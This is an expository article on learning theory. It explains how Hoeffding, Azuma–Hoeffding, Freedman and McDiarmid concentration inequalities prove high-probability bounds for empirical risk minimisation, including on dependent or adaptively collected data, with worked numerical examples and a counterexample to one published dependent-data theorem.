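# How martingale concentration is used to prove that empirical risk minimisation succeeds with high probability

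## What has to happen for empirical risk minimisation to go wrong?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to fit a model to data in statistics and machine learning, chooses the candidate model with the smallest average loss on the observations. Least-squares regression and maximum likelihood are both examples. Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed a theory to determine whether the model ERM chooses also has close to the smallest expected loss. When the observations are independent draws from one source and there are finitely many candidates, a few lines of algebra and one classical inequality are enough to answer this question. When each observation may depend on earlier ones, mathematicians replace the classical inequality with one for martingales, which are running sums of random steps, each with expected value zero given everything that came before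 it.

A *loss* is a number that scores one prediction against one outcome. Squared error is the usual choice for regression; for classification there is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A *hypothesis* is a function that turns inputs into predictions, and the *hypothesis class* $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions under consideration. Write $\ell_t(f)$ for the loss of hypothesis $f$ on observation $t$. Then

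$$\hat L(f)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \ell_t(f)\qquad\text{and}\qquad L(f)=\mathbb E[\ell(f)]$$

are the average loss on $n$ observations and the *risk*, the expected loss on a fresh observation from the same source. ERM returns a hypothesis $\hat f$ that minimises $\hat L$. Its user would rather minimise $L$, but $L$ depends on a distribution that nobody knows. The price of the substitution is the *excess risk* $L(\hat f)-L(f^*)$, where $f^*$ is the hypothesis of lowest risk in the class. The class does have to leave something out: with no restriction at all, as Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, point out, learning a good predictor takes a number of examples that grows with the number of possible inputs.

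A very unrepresentative sample is always possible, so no theorem can guarantee a small excess risk on every data set. Instead, the theorems guarantee that the excess risk is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the whole data set, where the user chooses $\delta$. If a hundred laboratories each collected their own data and ran ERM with $\delta=0.01$, we should expect at most one of them to get a hypothesis with excess risk above $\varepsilon$, but we could not tell which one from the guarantee. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, traces the usual name for such statements, "probably approximately correct", to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant.

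### Bad events

Compare any hypothesis $f$ with $f^*$ on the same observation and call the difference $z_t(f)=\ell_t(f)-\ell_t(f^*)$ its *excess loss*. ERM picked $\hat f$ because no member of the class had a smaller total loss, and $f^*$ is a member of the class. So

$$\sum_{t=1}^n z_t(\hat f)\le 0 .$$

There is no probability in this line, and no assumption about where the data came from. But it already says what has to happen for ERM to go wrong. If ERM returns a hypothesis with excess risk above $\varepsilon$, then some hypothesis with excess risk above $\varepsilon$ has a total excess loss on the data of zero or less. In symbols,

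$$\{L(\hat f)-L(f^*)>\varepsilon\}\;\subseteq\bigcup_{f:\,L(f)-L(f^*)>\varepsilon}\Big\{\sum_{t=1}^n z_t(f)\le 0\Big\}.$$

Over 10,000 observations, a hypothesis whose excess risk is 0.05 should have a total excess loss of about 500. ERM can select it over $f^*$ only if that total is zero or below, which is very unlikely.

The argument requires $f^*$ to be in the class that ERM searches. Some proofs compare with the true conditional mean of the outcome instead of the best member of the class, so their inequality requires the class to contain that true function, which is called the *realisable* case. Exact minimisation matters less. If an optimiser stops at an average loss 0.001 above the minimum, the total excess loss over $f^*$ can be as high as $0.001n$ instead of zero, which adds 0.001 to the final bound.

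Because of the inclusion, we can study a list of events instead of the algorithm itself. A *bad event* is a set of possible data sets on which the guarantee could fail. We list all the bad events, bound the probability of each, and add up the bounds. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of the events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent. When no bad event occurs, the rest of the proof is algebra. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) starts every analysis of ERM from a deterministic inequality of this sort: the excess risk of $\hat f$ is at most the amount by which the data understate the loss of $\hat f$ relative to that of $f^*$.

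Most failures come from two kinds of bad event. The first is the misleading comparison just described, in which a poor hypothesis does as well as or better than a good one on the observed losses. The second is a variance estimate that is far too small. Sharper proofs often rely on an average square computed from the data, such as the average squared difference between two functions' predictions or an estimate of the noise in the outcomes. If that number falls far below its true value, two quite different functions look alike, or an error bar is much too narrow. This can easily happen when two hypotheses disagree only on a rare input. If the input turns up on average once in 10,000 observations, there is a 37% chance that it never appears in 10,000 independent observations, and then the measured difference is exactly zero.

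### A thousand hypotheses and ten thousand observations

For a class of 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 independent observations, losses between 0 and 1, and $\delta=0.01$, how much can a hypothesis's average loss differ from its risk?

For a single hypothesis the answer comes from an inequality of 1963. Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a reprint of the original article, derived bounds on the probability that a sum of independent bounded variables exceeds its mean by a given amount. They depend only on the endpoints of the variables' ranges. In the two-sided form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, applied to losses in $[0,1]$, the inequality reads

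$$\mathbb P\big(|\hat L(f)-L(f)|\ge s\big)\le 2e^{-2ns^2}.$$

The proof is short, and one step in it matters for everything that follows. Alquier lays it out for a fixed predictor. To bound the chance that $L(f)-\hat L(f)$ exceeds $s$, multiply both sides by $\lambda n$ for some positive $\lambda$ and exponentiate. Markov's inequality (a non-negative variable exceeds a level $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$) then gives

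$$\mathbb P\big(L(f)-\hat L(f)>s\big)\le e^{-\lambda n s}\;\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{t=1}^n e^{\lambda (L(f)-\ell_t(f))}\Big].$$

Because the observations are independent, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations. Each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, since each loss lies in an interval of length one. The bound is therefore $e^{n\lambda^2/8-\lambda ns}$, which is smallest at $\lambda=4s$, where it equals $e^{-2ns^2}$. The same argument bounds deviations in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

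With 10,000 observations and $\delta=0.01$, this puts the average loss of one hypothesis within 0.016 of its risk. That guarantee does not carry over to $\hat f$. As van der Laan's guide explains, the average loss of $\hat f$ is random both because the sample is random and because ERM used that same sample to choose $\hat f$. Hoeffding's inequality accounts only for the first source of randomness. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses guess coin flips independently of one another, each with risk exactly 0.5. The lowest average loss among them will typically be around 0.484, so selection alone produces a gap of about 0.016 between average loss and risk.

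The cure is to demand that the bound hold for all 1,000 hypotheses at once, so that it holds for whichever one ERM picks. Each hypothesis gets a thousandth of the allowed failure probability, and the union bound adds these up to $\delta$. Solving $2\cdot 1000\cdot e^{-2ns^2}=\delta$ for $s$ gives

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\cdot 1000/0.01)}{2\cdot 10{,}000}}\approx 0.025 .$$

So with probability at least 99%, every hypothesis in the class has an average loss within about 0.025 of its risk. If the chosen hypothesis averaged 0.10 on the data, its risk is at most about 0.125. The lecture notes *Crash course on learning theory, part 1* give this uniform closeness as the basic reason ERM works.

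The excess risk follows by splitting it into three differences, as Foster and Rakhlin do:

$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\big[L(\hat f)-\hat L(\hat f)\big]+\big[\hat L(\hat f)-\hat L(f^*)\big]+\big[\hat L(f^*)-L(f^*)\big].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, by the same inclusion argument as before. Each outer bracket is at most 0.0247, so ERM's excess risk is at most about 0.049.

One can also skip the three brackets and apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the total excess loss of each poor hypothesis. That gives 0.048, which is hardly an improvement. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the excess loss, which is −1 to 1 even when two hypotheses nearly always agree.

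The union bound adds little to the error because the number of hypotheses enters only through a logarithm. Having a million hypotheses instead of a thousand would raise the 0.025 to only 0.031. Keeping a thousand but allowing one failure in a million instead of one in a hundred would raise it to 0.033. Halving the error, however, takes four times as many observations. An infinite class needs a different argument, because summing the same probability over infinitely many events gives no useful bound.

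### Where independence came in

The proof used independence to turn the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. The inclusion and the union bound did not need it. The proof also relied on having one common source, which made the expected loss the same number $L(f)$ at every step.

Hoeffding's bound can fail completely when the observations are not independent. Suppose every observation is a copy of the first. A hypothesis that errs on half of all inputs has a risk of 0.5, but its average loss is then either 0 or 1, so the two differ by 0.5 however large the data set is. For 10,000 observations, Hoeffding's formula would give a probability of at most $2e^{-5000}$ for a gap this large, but the actual probability is 1.

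Real data are seldom that bad, but they are usually dependent. *Conditional Risk Minimization for Stochastic Processes* (Zimin and Lampert, 2015) gives the textbook example of sorting e-mail into spam and non-spam, where the content of later messages between two people depends on the earlier ones. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (Lauer, 2023) lists speech recognition, the modelling of dynamical systems, and handwriting recognition, where the images of characters come from a string of letters that forms a meaningful text. In running text, the next word depends heavily on the words before it, which is what makes it predictable.

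Some learners influence their own data. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) describes self-training, in which an algorithm fits a model to labelled examples, uses it to label more examples, adds those with high confidence scores to the training set, and fits again. The labels added in each round depend on the model from the round before. Active learning, boosting and bandit algorithms (which choose an action, receive only its payoff, and adjust) have the same feedback loop. In all of these methods, later samples need not be independent draws from the population the user cares about.

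Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data*, give two reasons why the usual guarantees for ERM fail on bandit data. First, the algorithm chooses some actions more often than others in some situations, so the mix of cases in the data differs from the mix in the target population. This has to be corrected by reweighting. Second, the algorithm changes how it chooses actions as the data come in, which makes the observations dependent. Martingale methods deal with this dependence. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) combines reweighting with martingale methods. It gives bounds on the largest of a collection of martingales and uses one of these bounds to derive error rates for weighted ERM.

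No such inequality can rule out every failure. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two options, one that always gives a reward of 1/2 and one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. A learner tries each once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 1/4, the better option gives 0 on its only trial, and the learner never returns to it. Foster and Rakhlin attribute this failure to the missing feedback, not to the sequential arrival of the data. If the learner had seen both rewards in every round, its greedy rule would have been ERM on independent data, and the ordinary guarantee would have applied.

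### Conditioning on the past

To replace the broken step, we track what an observer knows at each moment. Let $\mathcal G_t$ be the information available after observation $t$. The sequence $\mathcal G_0\subset\mathcal G_1\subset\cdots\subset\mathcal G_n$ is a *filtration*. A quantity for step $t$ is *predictable* if $\mathcal G_{t-1}$ determines it. For example, a bandit algorithm's rule for choosing its action in round $t$ is predictable, but the payoff is not. A *martingale difference* is a random increment $D_t$ that becomes known at step $t$ and has mean zero given the past, $\mathbb E[D_t\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}]=0$.

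Any sequence of bounded losses yields martingale differences by subtraction. For a hypothesis $f$ that someone fixed in advance, set

$$D_t(f)=\ell_t(f)-\mathbb E[\ell_t(f)\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}],\qquad \bar L(f)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb E[\ell_t(f)\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}].$$

The second quantity is the *conditional risk*, which is the expected loss at each step given what had happened by then, averaged over the steps. The *loss gap* $\hat L(f)-\bar L(f)$ is the average of the $D_t(f)$.

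For example, suppose a spam filter makes errors in runs because messages from the same correspondent resemble each other. It misclassifies the first message with probability 0.2. After that, the probability of an error is 0.6 if the previous message was misclassified and 0.1 if it was classified correctly. Suppose the filter sees three messages and gets the first wrong and the other two right.

| Message | Chance of error given the past | Loss | Martingale difference |
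|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Average | 0.300 | 0.333 | +0.033 |

The second column is predictable, and its average is the conditional risk, 0.30. The losses depend on one another, but the differences still have mean zero at every step. Just before the second message, for example, the difference will be +0.4 with probability 0.6 or −0.6 with probability 0.4, which gives a mean of zero. The differences are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, as for independent variables. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality uses this zero-mean property to give an exponential bound. The 0.025 and 0.049 of the running example still hold if conditional risk replaces risk. Freedman's inequality gives a tighter bound when the variances are small.

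This argument requires the function to be fixed in advance. ERM chooses $\hat f$ only after the last observation, so $\hat f$ is not yet known at step 1, and the differences $D_t(\hat f)$ need not have mean zero given the past. The union bound over the class solves this problem, as it did for independent data.

The guarantee now covers a different quantity. Zimin and Lampert use *marginal risk* for the expected loss on a new observation whatever came before it, which is what most people have in mind when they ask how a model will do on fresh data. It equals the conditional risk for independent draws from one source, but the two can differ drastically for dependent data. The spam filter has a marginal risk of 0.20 at every message, while its conditional risk is 0.30 along the path in the table and would have been 0.13 if it had got all three messages right. In this example the difference shrinks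 with time, because the influence of an error halves with each further message, and over 10,000 messages the conditional risk would settle close to 0.20.

When the sample is 10,000 copies of one observation, conditional risk can stay far from the error rate on fresh inputs. The first copy determines every later loss, so for a hypothesis that errs on half of all fresh inputs, average loss and conditional risk agree to within 0.00005, and the martingale guarantee easily holds. If that hypothesis happens to be right on the first copy, its conditional risk is only 0.00005.

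Which of the two risks matters depends on the use. Zimin and Lampert argue for conditioning on the past when the task is to predict what comes next in the same sequence, as when a self-driving car has to detect a pedestrian ahead under the current conditions. (Their version conditions on recent history and covers only the next step, whereas $\bar L$ averages over the steps already taken.) Lauer objects that conditional risk refers only to the path the training data followed. An engineer who fits a model of a machine offline, then uses it after someone has reset the machine, needs the average over all the paths the machine might have taken.

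## How do martingale concentration inequalities bound a probability?

In Hoeffding's proof, independence turns the expectation of a product of $n$ factors into a product of $n$ expectations. Without independence, we can still remove the factors one at a time, starting with the last, as long as we can bound each factor's expected value given everything that came before it. The main martingale inequalities are all proved this way and differ mostly in how they bound each factor's expected value.

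Fix a hypothesis before the data arrive, let $D_t$ be its martingale differences, and let $S_t=D_1+\cdots+D_t$. The loss gap is then $S_n/n$, so we need to show that $S_n$ is unlikely to be large.

### From a sum to a supermartingale

Pick a number $\lambda>0$ and suppose that at every step

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda D_t}\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}\big]\le e^{\psi(\lambda)\,v_t},$$

where $\psi$ is some fixed function and $v_t$ is a predictable measure of how large the next increment could be. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, recover dozens of published inequalities from conditions of this kind by changing $\psi$ and $v_t$. Now define

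$$M_t=\exp\big(\lambda S_t-\psi(\lambda)V_t\big),\qquad V_t=v_1+\cdots+v_t,\qquad M_0=1.$$

Given the past, the only unknown part of $M_t$ is $D_t$. Everything else comes outside the conditional expectation:

$$\mathbb E[M_t\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}]=M_{t-1}\,e^{-\psi(\lambda)v_t}\,\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda D_t}\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}\big]\le M_{t-1}.$$

A process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is a *supermartingale*. One can think of $M_t$ as the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays games that are fair or worse. Averaging backwards from the last step to the first gives $\mathbb E[M_n]\le 1$. By Markov's inequality, $M_n$ reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

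$$S_n<\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\psi(\lambda)}{\lambda}V_n .$$

This is the *fixed-$\lambda$ form*. Increasing $\lambda$ shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, so a good bound needs a $\lambda$ that balances them.

The same argument gives the same bound for all times at once. Suppose the gambler quits as soon as the fortune reaches $1/\delta$. Quitting cannot turn an unfavourable game into a favourable one, so the expected fortune at time $n$ is still at most 1. If the gambler has quit by time $n$, the fortune is at least $1/\delta$, and by Markov's inequality this has probability at most $\delta$. This holds for every $n$, so the probability that $M_t$ *ever* reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. Many authors credit it to Joseph Doob, although Howard and colleagues point out that Doob acknowledged Ville's priority at length.

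### Azuma–Hoeffding: using only the range

Suppose that, before step $t$, the past determines an interval of length $c_t$ that must contain $D_t$. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda D_t}\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2c_t^2/8}.$$

To see why, let $K(\lambda)$ be the logarithm of the left side. Then $K(0)=0$, and $K'(0)=0$ because $D_t$ has conditional mean zero. The second derivative $K''(\lambda)$ is the variance that $D_t$ would have if we reweighted its outcomes in proportion to $e^{\lambda D_t}$. A variable confined to an interval of length $c_t$ has variance at most $c_t^2/4$, whatever the weights, so $K''(\lambda)\le c_t^2/4$. Integrating twice gives $K(\lambda)\le\lambda^2c_t^2/8$.

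So we can take $\psi(\lambda)=\lambda^2/8$ and $v_t=c_t^2$. If the lengths $c_t$ are constants, the probability that $S_n\ge x$ is at most $\exp(-\lambda x+\lambda^2\sum_t c_t^2/8)$. The best choice is $\lambda=4x/\sum_t c_t^2$, which gives the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality:

$$\mathbb P(S_n\ge x)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{2x^2}{\sum_{t=1}^n c_t^2}\Big),\qquad\text{or}\qquad S_n<\sqrt{\tfrac12\textstyle\sum_t c_t^2\,\ln(1/\delta)}\ \text{ with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

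Hoeffding had already remarked in 1963 that his argument extends to martingales, and Kazuoki Azuma developed the extension in 1967.

If each of 10,000 increments lies between −1 and 1, then $c_t=2$, and with $\delta=0.01$ the bound on their sum is about 303. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) states a two-sided version, with $\ln(2/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$, which would give about 326 here.

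For losses between 0 and 1, we can lower the bound of 303 on the sum. If the conditional expected loss at step $t$ is $p_t$, then $D_t$ lies between $-p_t$ and $1-p_t$. These endpoints depend only on past data, and the interval always has length one. With $c_t=1$, the bound falls to 152. The exponent is then the same as the one Hoeffding obtained for independent losses, and four times the one we get by using only $|D_t|\le1$.

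Ville's inequality extends the bound of 303 at $n=10{,}000$ to all times. For increments of size at most 1, the best $\lambda$ at $n=10{,}000$ is about 0.030. With that $\lambda$, the fixed-$\lambda$ form gives $S_t<151.7+0.0152\,t$ for every $t$ simultaneously, with probability at least 99%. At $t=10{,}000$ this bound is 303, the same as the bound for that time alone. It is looser at other times. At $t=1{,}000$, for example, it is 167, whereas a bound for that time alone would be 96.

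### Freedman: using the variance

Consider a spam filter that misclassifies each message with probability 0.01, whatever happened before. The martingale difference for each message is +0.99 with probability 0.01 and −0.01 otherwise. The largest step is nearly 1, but large steps are rare, so the variance is only about 0.01. David Freedman's 1975 inequality takes advantage of this small variance, while Azuma–Hoeffding does not. *A gentle introduction to the differential equation method and dynamic concentration* (2020) recommends Freedman's inequality for increments of this sort and explains that the one-step variance roughly replaces the squared step size.

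Suppose $D_t\le R$ at every step. No lower bound is necessary, although heavy-tailed noise, which has no such $R$, needs other tools. Let $v_t=\mathbb E[D_t^2\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}]$ be the variance of the increment given the past, so that $V_t$ is now the predictable variance up to time $t$. The ratio $(e^z-1-z)/z^2$ increases with $z$, so we can replace it by its value at the largest possible step:

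$$e^{\lambda D_t}\le 1+\lambda D_t+\varphi(\lambda)D_t^2,\qquad \varphi(\lambda)=\frac{e^{\lambda R}-1-\lambda R}{R^2}.$$

Taking the expectation given the past removes the middle term, because $D_t$ has conditional mean zero, and leaves $1+\varphi(\lambda)v_t$, which is at most $e^{\varphi(\lambda)v_t}$. Therefore $\exp(\lambda S_t-\varphi(\lambda)V_t)$ is a supermartingale. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) writes out Freedman's proof, which uses the same supermartingale and also allows increments whose conditional mean is below zero.

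If at some time $S_t\ge x$ while $V_t\le v$, then the supermartingale is at least $\exp(\lambda x-\varphi(\lambda)v)$ at that time. Ville's inequality bounds the probability of this by $\exp(-\lambda x+\varphi(\lambda)v)$. The best choice is $\lambda=\frac1R\ln(1+Rx/v)$. After a little calculus this gives the form that Tropp (2011), in *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*, uses:

$$\mathbb P\big(\text{for some }t,\ S_t\ge x\text{ and }V_t\le v\big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{x^2/2}{v+Rx/3}\Big).$$

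*Large Deviations Inequalities for Unequal Probability Sampling Without Replacement* (2024) notes that the constant is slightly better than in Freedman's original. For $x$ well below $3v/R$, the bound behaves like the tail of a normal distribution with variance $v$. For much larger $x$, the exponent grows only in proportion to $x$, since a few steps of size $R$ could then account for most of the sum.

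Setting the right side equal to $\delta$ and solving a quadratic gives the square-root form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, either $V_n>v$ or

$$S_n<\sqrt{2v\ln(1/\delta)}+\tfrac{2R}{3}\ln(1/\delta).$$

For 10,000 increments of size at most 1 and variance 0.01, we have $v=100$ and $R=1$. Freedman's inequality then gives a bound of $30.3+3.1$, or about 33, compared with 303 from Azuma's. For the spam filter, whose losses lie between 0 and 1, Azuma's bound can be reduced to 152, but Freedman's is still much smaller. Freedman's bound is also fairly close to the true value. If the errors are independent, the filter's error count has a 1% chance of exceeding its expected value of 100 by about 24 or more. Freedman's inequality has no advantage when the variance is as large as the range permits. With variance 1 instead of 0.01, it would give 307.

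### Why $\lambda$ cannot wait for the variance

Using Freedman's inequality requires supplying a constant cap $v$, but the actual $V_n$ is usually random. For example, with the spam filter whose errors come in runs, the variance of the next increment depends on whether the filter got the last message right.

The fixed-$\lambda$ form holds even when $V_n$ is random, but we must choose $\lambda$ without looking at $V_n$. Choosing the $\lambda$ that balances the two terms after seeing $V_n$ would give a bound of about $\sqrt{2V_n\ln(1/\delta)}$ with no cap, but the proof would fail. Because $v_t$ is predictable, we know each $v_t$ one step ahead, but we do not know the total at the start. A $\lambda$ that depends on $V_n$ also depends on the early increments, so it is not a constant given the past, and the bound on $\mathbb E[e^{\lambda D_1}]$ no longer applies.

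The resulting bound is false, as a stopped coin game shows. A player flips a fair coin up to $n$ times, adding 1 to the running sum $S_t$ for heads and subtracting 1 for tails, and stops as soon as $S_t$ exceeds $\sqrt{2t\ln 100}+3.1$. All later increments are zero, so $S_t$ is still a martingale, and $V_n$ is the number of flips made. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the running sum of fair coin flips eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $\sqrt t$, so if $n$ is large enough, the player almost certainly stops before the end. $S_n$ then exceeds the square-root bound with $V_n$ in place of $v$, so the bound fails nearly always instead of 1% of the time.

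The simplest of several ways to repair the argument is to use an upper bound $v$ on $V_n$ that holds always or nearly always. Freedman's inequality bounds the probability that $S_n\ge x$ *and* $V_n\le v$, so adding the probability that $V_n>v$ gives a bound on the probability that $S_n\ge x$. *Near-Optimal Space and Time Cut Sparsification in Turnstile Streams* (2026) does this to use a variance bound that holds only on a good event, without conditioning the increments on that event. Conditioning would be a mistake, because an increment with mean zero given the past may not have mean zero once we also know that the variance will be small.

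Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees*, replace the cap with a guess. For $\lambda\le 1/R$, the function $\varphi(\lambda)$ is at most $(e-2)\lambda^2$, where $e-2\approx0.718$. Choose a guess $V'$ before seeing any data, and set $\lambda$ to the value that would be best if $V_n$ equalled $V'$. Provided $V'\ge R^2\ln(1/\delta)/(e-2)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

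$$S_n\le\sqrt{(e-2)\ln(1/\delta)}\,\Big(\frac{V_n}{\sqrt{V'}}+\sqrt{V'}\Big).$$

The guess $V'$ does not have to be an upper bound on $V_n$. Suppose we guess 100. If $V_n$ turns out to be 100, the bound is 36. If it turns out to be 400, the bound is 91, where a correct guess would have given 73. If it turns out to be 25, the bound is 23 instead of 18. So a guess that is wrong by a factor of four in either direction makes the bound 25% larger. In their analysis of a bandit algorithm with $K$ actions and $T$ rounds, Beygelzimer and colleagues use $V'=KT$, which they know before the first round. Their theorem requires $V'$ to be chosen in advance, because the proof fixes $\lambda$ first. In the statement, however, "for any $V'$" comes after "with probability at least $1-\delta$", which could be read as allowing $V'=V_n$ to be set at the end. The stopped coin game shows that the theorem would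 be false under that reading.

If we have no good guess for $V_n$, we can apply Freedman's inequality at several values of $v$ and combine the results with a union bound. Over 10,000 steps, increments of size at most 1 have a predictable variance of at most 10,000. Halving this repeatedly gives eight caps, from 10,000 down to about 78, and we apply the inequality to each with failure probability $\delta/8$. If $V_n$ turns out to be 100, the smallest cap above it is 156, and the bound is about 50. Starting from a much cruder upper limit of ten million would require ten more caps but raise the bound only to about 53.

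*Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) uses such a grid, starting at $R^2$ and growing geometrically. *False discovery proportion envelopes with m-consistency* (2023) calls the technique "stitching", since each Freedman bound is accurate over one stretch of accumulated variance. (Both go on to replace $V_n$ with a variance computed from the data, which requires a further concentration argument.) The version in Chen and colleagues packages the grid into a single formula. If the increments have size at most $B$, and $V_n$ never exceeds a constant $\sigma^2$, then for any whole number $K_0\ge1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

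$$|S_n|\le\sqrt{8\max\{V_n,\ \sigma^2/2^{K_0}\}\ln\frac{2K_0}{\delta}}+\frac43B\ln\frac{2K_0}{\delta}.$$

The number of halvings, $K_0$, appears inside a logarithm. The constants are loose. For example, with $\sigma^2=10{,}000$, $K_0=7$ and $V_n=100$, the formula gives 86, although it covers deviations in both directions.

The value of $\lambda$ can also change during the run. *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014) uses a sequence $\lambda_t$ that never increases, with each value fixed before the increment $D_t$ it multiplies. Such a sequence can respond to the variance accumulated so far. However, the supermartingale argument alone then controls the sum of $\lambda_tD_t$, and bounding $S_n$ takes additional work.

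For 10,000 increments of size at most 1 whose predictable variance turns out to be 100, the one-sided bounds at $\delta=0.01$ compare as follows.

| What we know before the data arrive | Method | Bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Size at most 1 | Azuma–Hoeffding | 303 |
| Each increment lies in a predictable interval of length 1 | Azuma–Hoeffding | 152 |
| Size at most 1 | Freedman with eight caps | 50 |
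| Size at most 1, and a guess of 100 for the variance | Beygelzimer and colleagues | 36 |
| Size at most 1, and variance never above 100 | Freedman | 33 |

### McDiarmid's inequality: beyond sums

The inequalities so far apply to the sum for one fixed hypothesis. For ERM we also want to control quantities such as the largest gap between risk and average loss over a whole class of hypotheses, which is a function of the data but not a sum.

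Let $g(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ be any bounded function of the observations. As the observations arrive, track the expected value of $g$ given the data so far:

$$Y_t=\mathbb E[g\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_t].$$

The sequence $(Y_t)$ is the *Doob martingale* of $g$. It starts at the overall mean $\mathbb E[g]$ and ends at $g$ itself, so $g-\mathbb E[g]$ is the sum of the increments $W_t=Y_t-Y_{t-1}$. Each increment has mean zero given the past, because $Y_{t-1}$ is the conditional mean of $Y_t$. This holds for dependent data too.

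To apply Azuma–Hoeffding, we need a predictable interval for each increment. Suppose that changing observation $t$ alone, with all the others held fixed, changes $g$ by at most $c_t$. If the observations are independent, then learning $Z_t$ tells us nothing about $Z_{t+1},\dots,Z_n$. Whatever value $Z_t$ takes, we compute $Y_t$ by averaging over the same distribution of future observations. Two possible values of $Z_t$ therefore lead to values of $Y_t$ that differ by at most $c_t$. In the derivation in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012), each increment accordingly lies in an interval of length $c_t$ whose left end the past determines, and the argument uses independence at exactly this point. Azuma–Hoeffding now gives McDiarmid's inequality:

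$$\mathbb P\big(g-\mathbb E[g]\ge x\big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{2x^2}{\sum_{t=1}^n c_t^2}\Big).$$

It takes its name from Colin McDiarmid, whose 1989 survey popularised the method, according to *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020).

For losses between 0 and 1, changing one observation moves each hypothesis's average loss by at most $1/n$, so it also moves the largest gap in the class by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that, with 10,000 independent observations, the largest gap exceeds its expected value by less than 0.0152 with probability at least 99%, however many hypotheses the class contains. The inequality does not bound that expected value.

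### Copies of one coin flip

Hoeffding's bound failed for 10,000 copies of one observation, and McDiarmid's also fails. Let the copied observation be a fair coin flip, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let $g$ be the average of the copies. Changing one argument of $g$ changes its value by $1/10{,}000$, so $c_t=1/n$. McDiarmid's formula gives a probability of at most $e^{-3200}$ that the average exceeds its mean of 0.5 by at least 0.4. The actual probability is 1/2, because the average is 1 whenever the flip is heads.

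The Doob martingale here starts at 0.5, jumps to 0 or 1 at the first observation, and stays there, so its first increment needs an interval of length 1, not $1/n$. Changing one argument of $g$ changes its value by at most $1/n$, but in this data set the first observation can't change without all the others changing too. With the correct lengths, 1 for the first step and 0 for the rest, Azuma–Hoeffding gives a bound of $e^{-0.32}\approx0.73$ for $x=0.4$, which is valid but not very useful.

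The Azuma–Hoeffding bound on the loss gap still holds when observations are dependent, because the gap is measured between each loss and its expected value given the past. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the difference between $g$ and its overall mean, and under dependence a single observation can carry information about that whole difference.

Lauer states McDiarmid's inequality for arbitrary dependent sequences, with the same constants $c_t$ and the same exponent as for independent data. The theorem is false as stated, because the copied coin satisfies all its conditions but violates its bound by the margin just calculated.

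The error is in the last part of the proof. Lauer first proves a version of Azuma–Hoeffding that requires predictable endpoints, and that version is sound. To apply it to the Doob martingale, the proof replaces $Z_t$ by an arbitrary value $z$ inside $g$, takes the expected value given the data up to and including step $t$, and uses the smallest and largest results over all $z$ as endpoints. It then treats these endpoints as known at step $t-1$, on the grounds that $z$ has replaced $Z_t$. But the expectation still conditions on $Z_t$, which carries information about the later observations. For the coin at step 1, the lower endpoint is $(n-1)Z_1/n$, which is 0 after tails and 0.9999 after heads. The interval has length $1/n$, as the proof requires, but its position depends on the result of the flip.

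The same example contradicts the classification bound in Lauer, whose proof does not use the faulty inequality. Suppose the copied coin supplies the labels and the class contains a single classifier, which always predicts heads. With 10,000 observations and $\delta=0.01$, the bound implies that the classifier's risk would be at most its average loss plus 0.065. The risk is 0.5, but half the time the average loss is 0. The proof compares the data with a second sample of independent draws and attaches a random sign to each of the $n$ differences. This step requires the signs to leave the distribution of the average difference unchanged. They do for independent observations, but with the copied coin the average difference is close to either 0.5 or −0.5 before the signs are attached and close to 0 afterwards.

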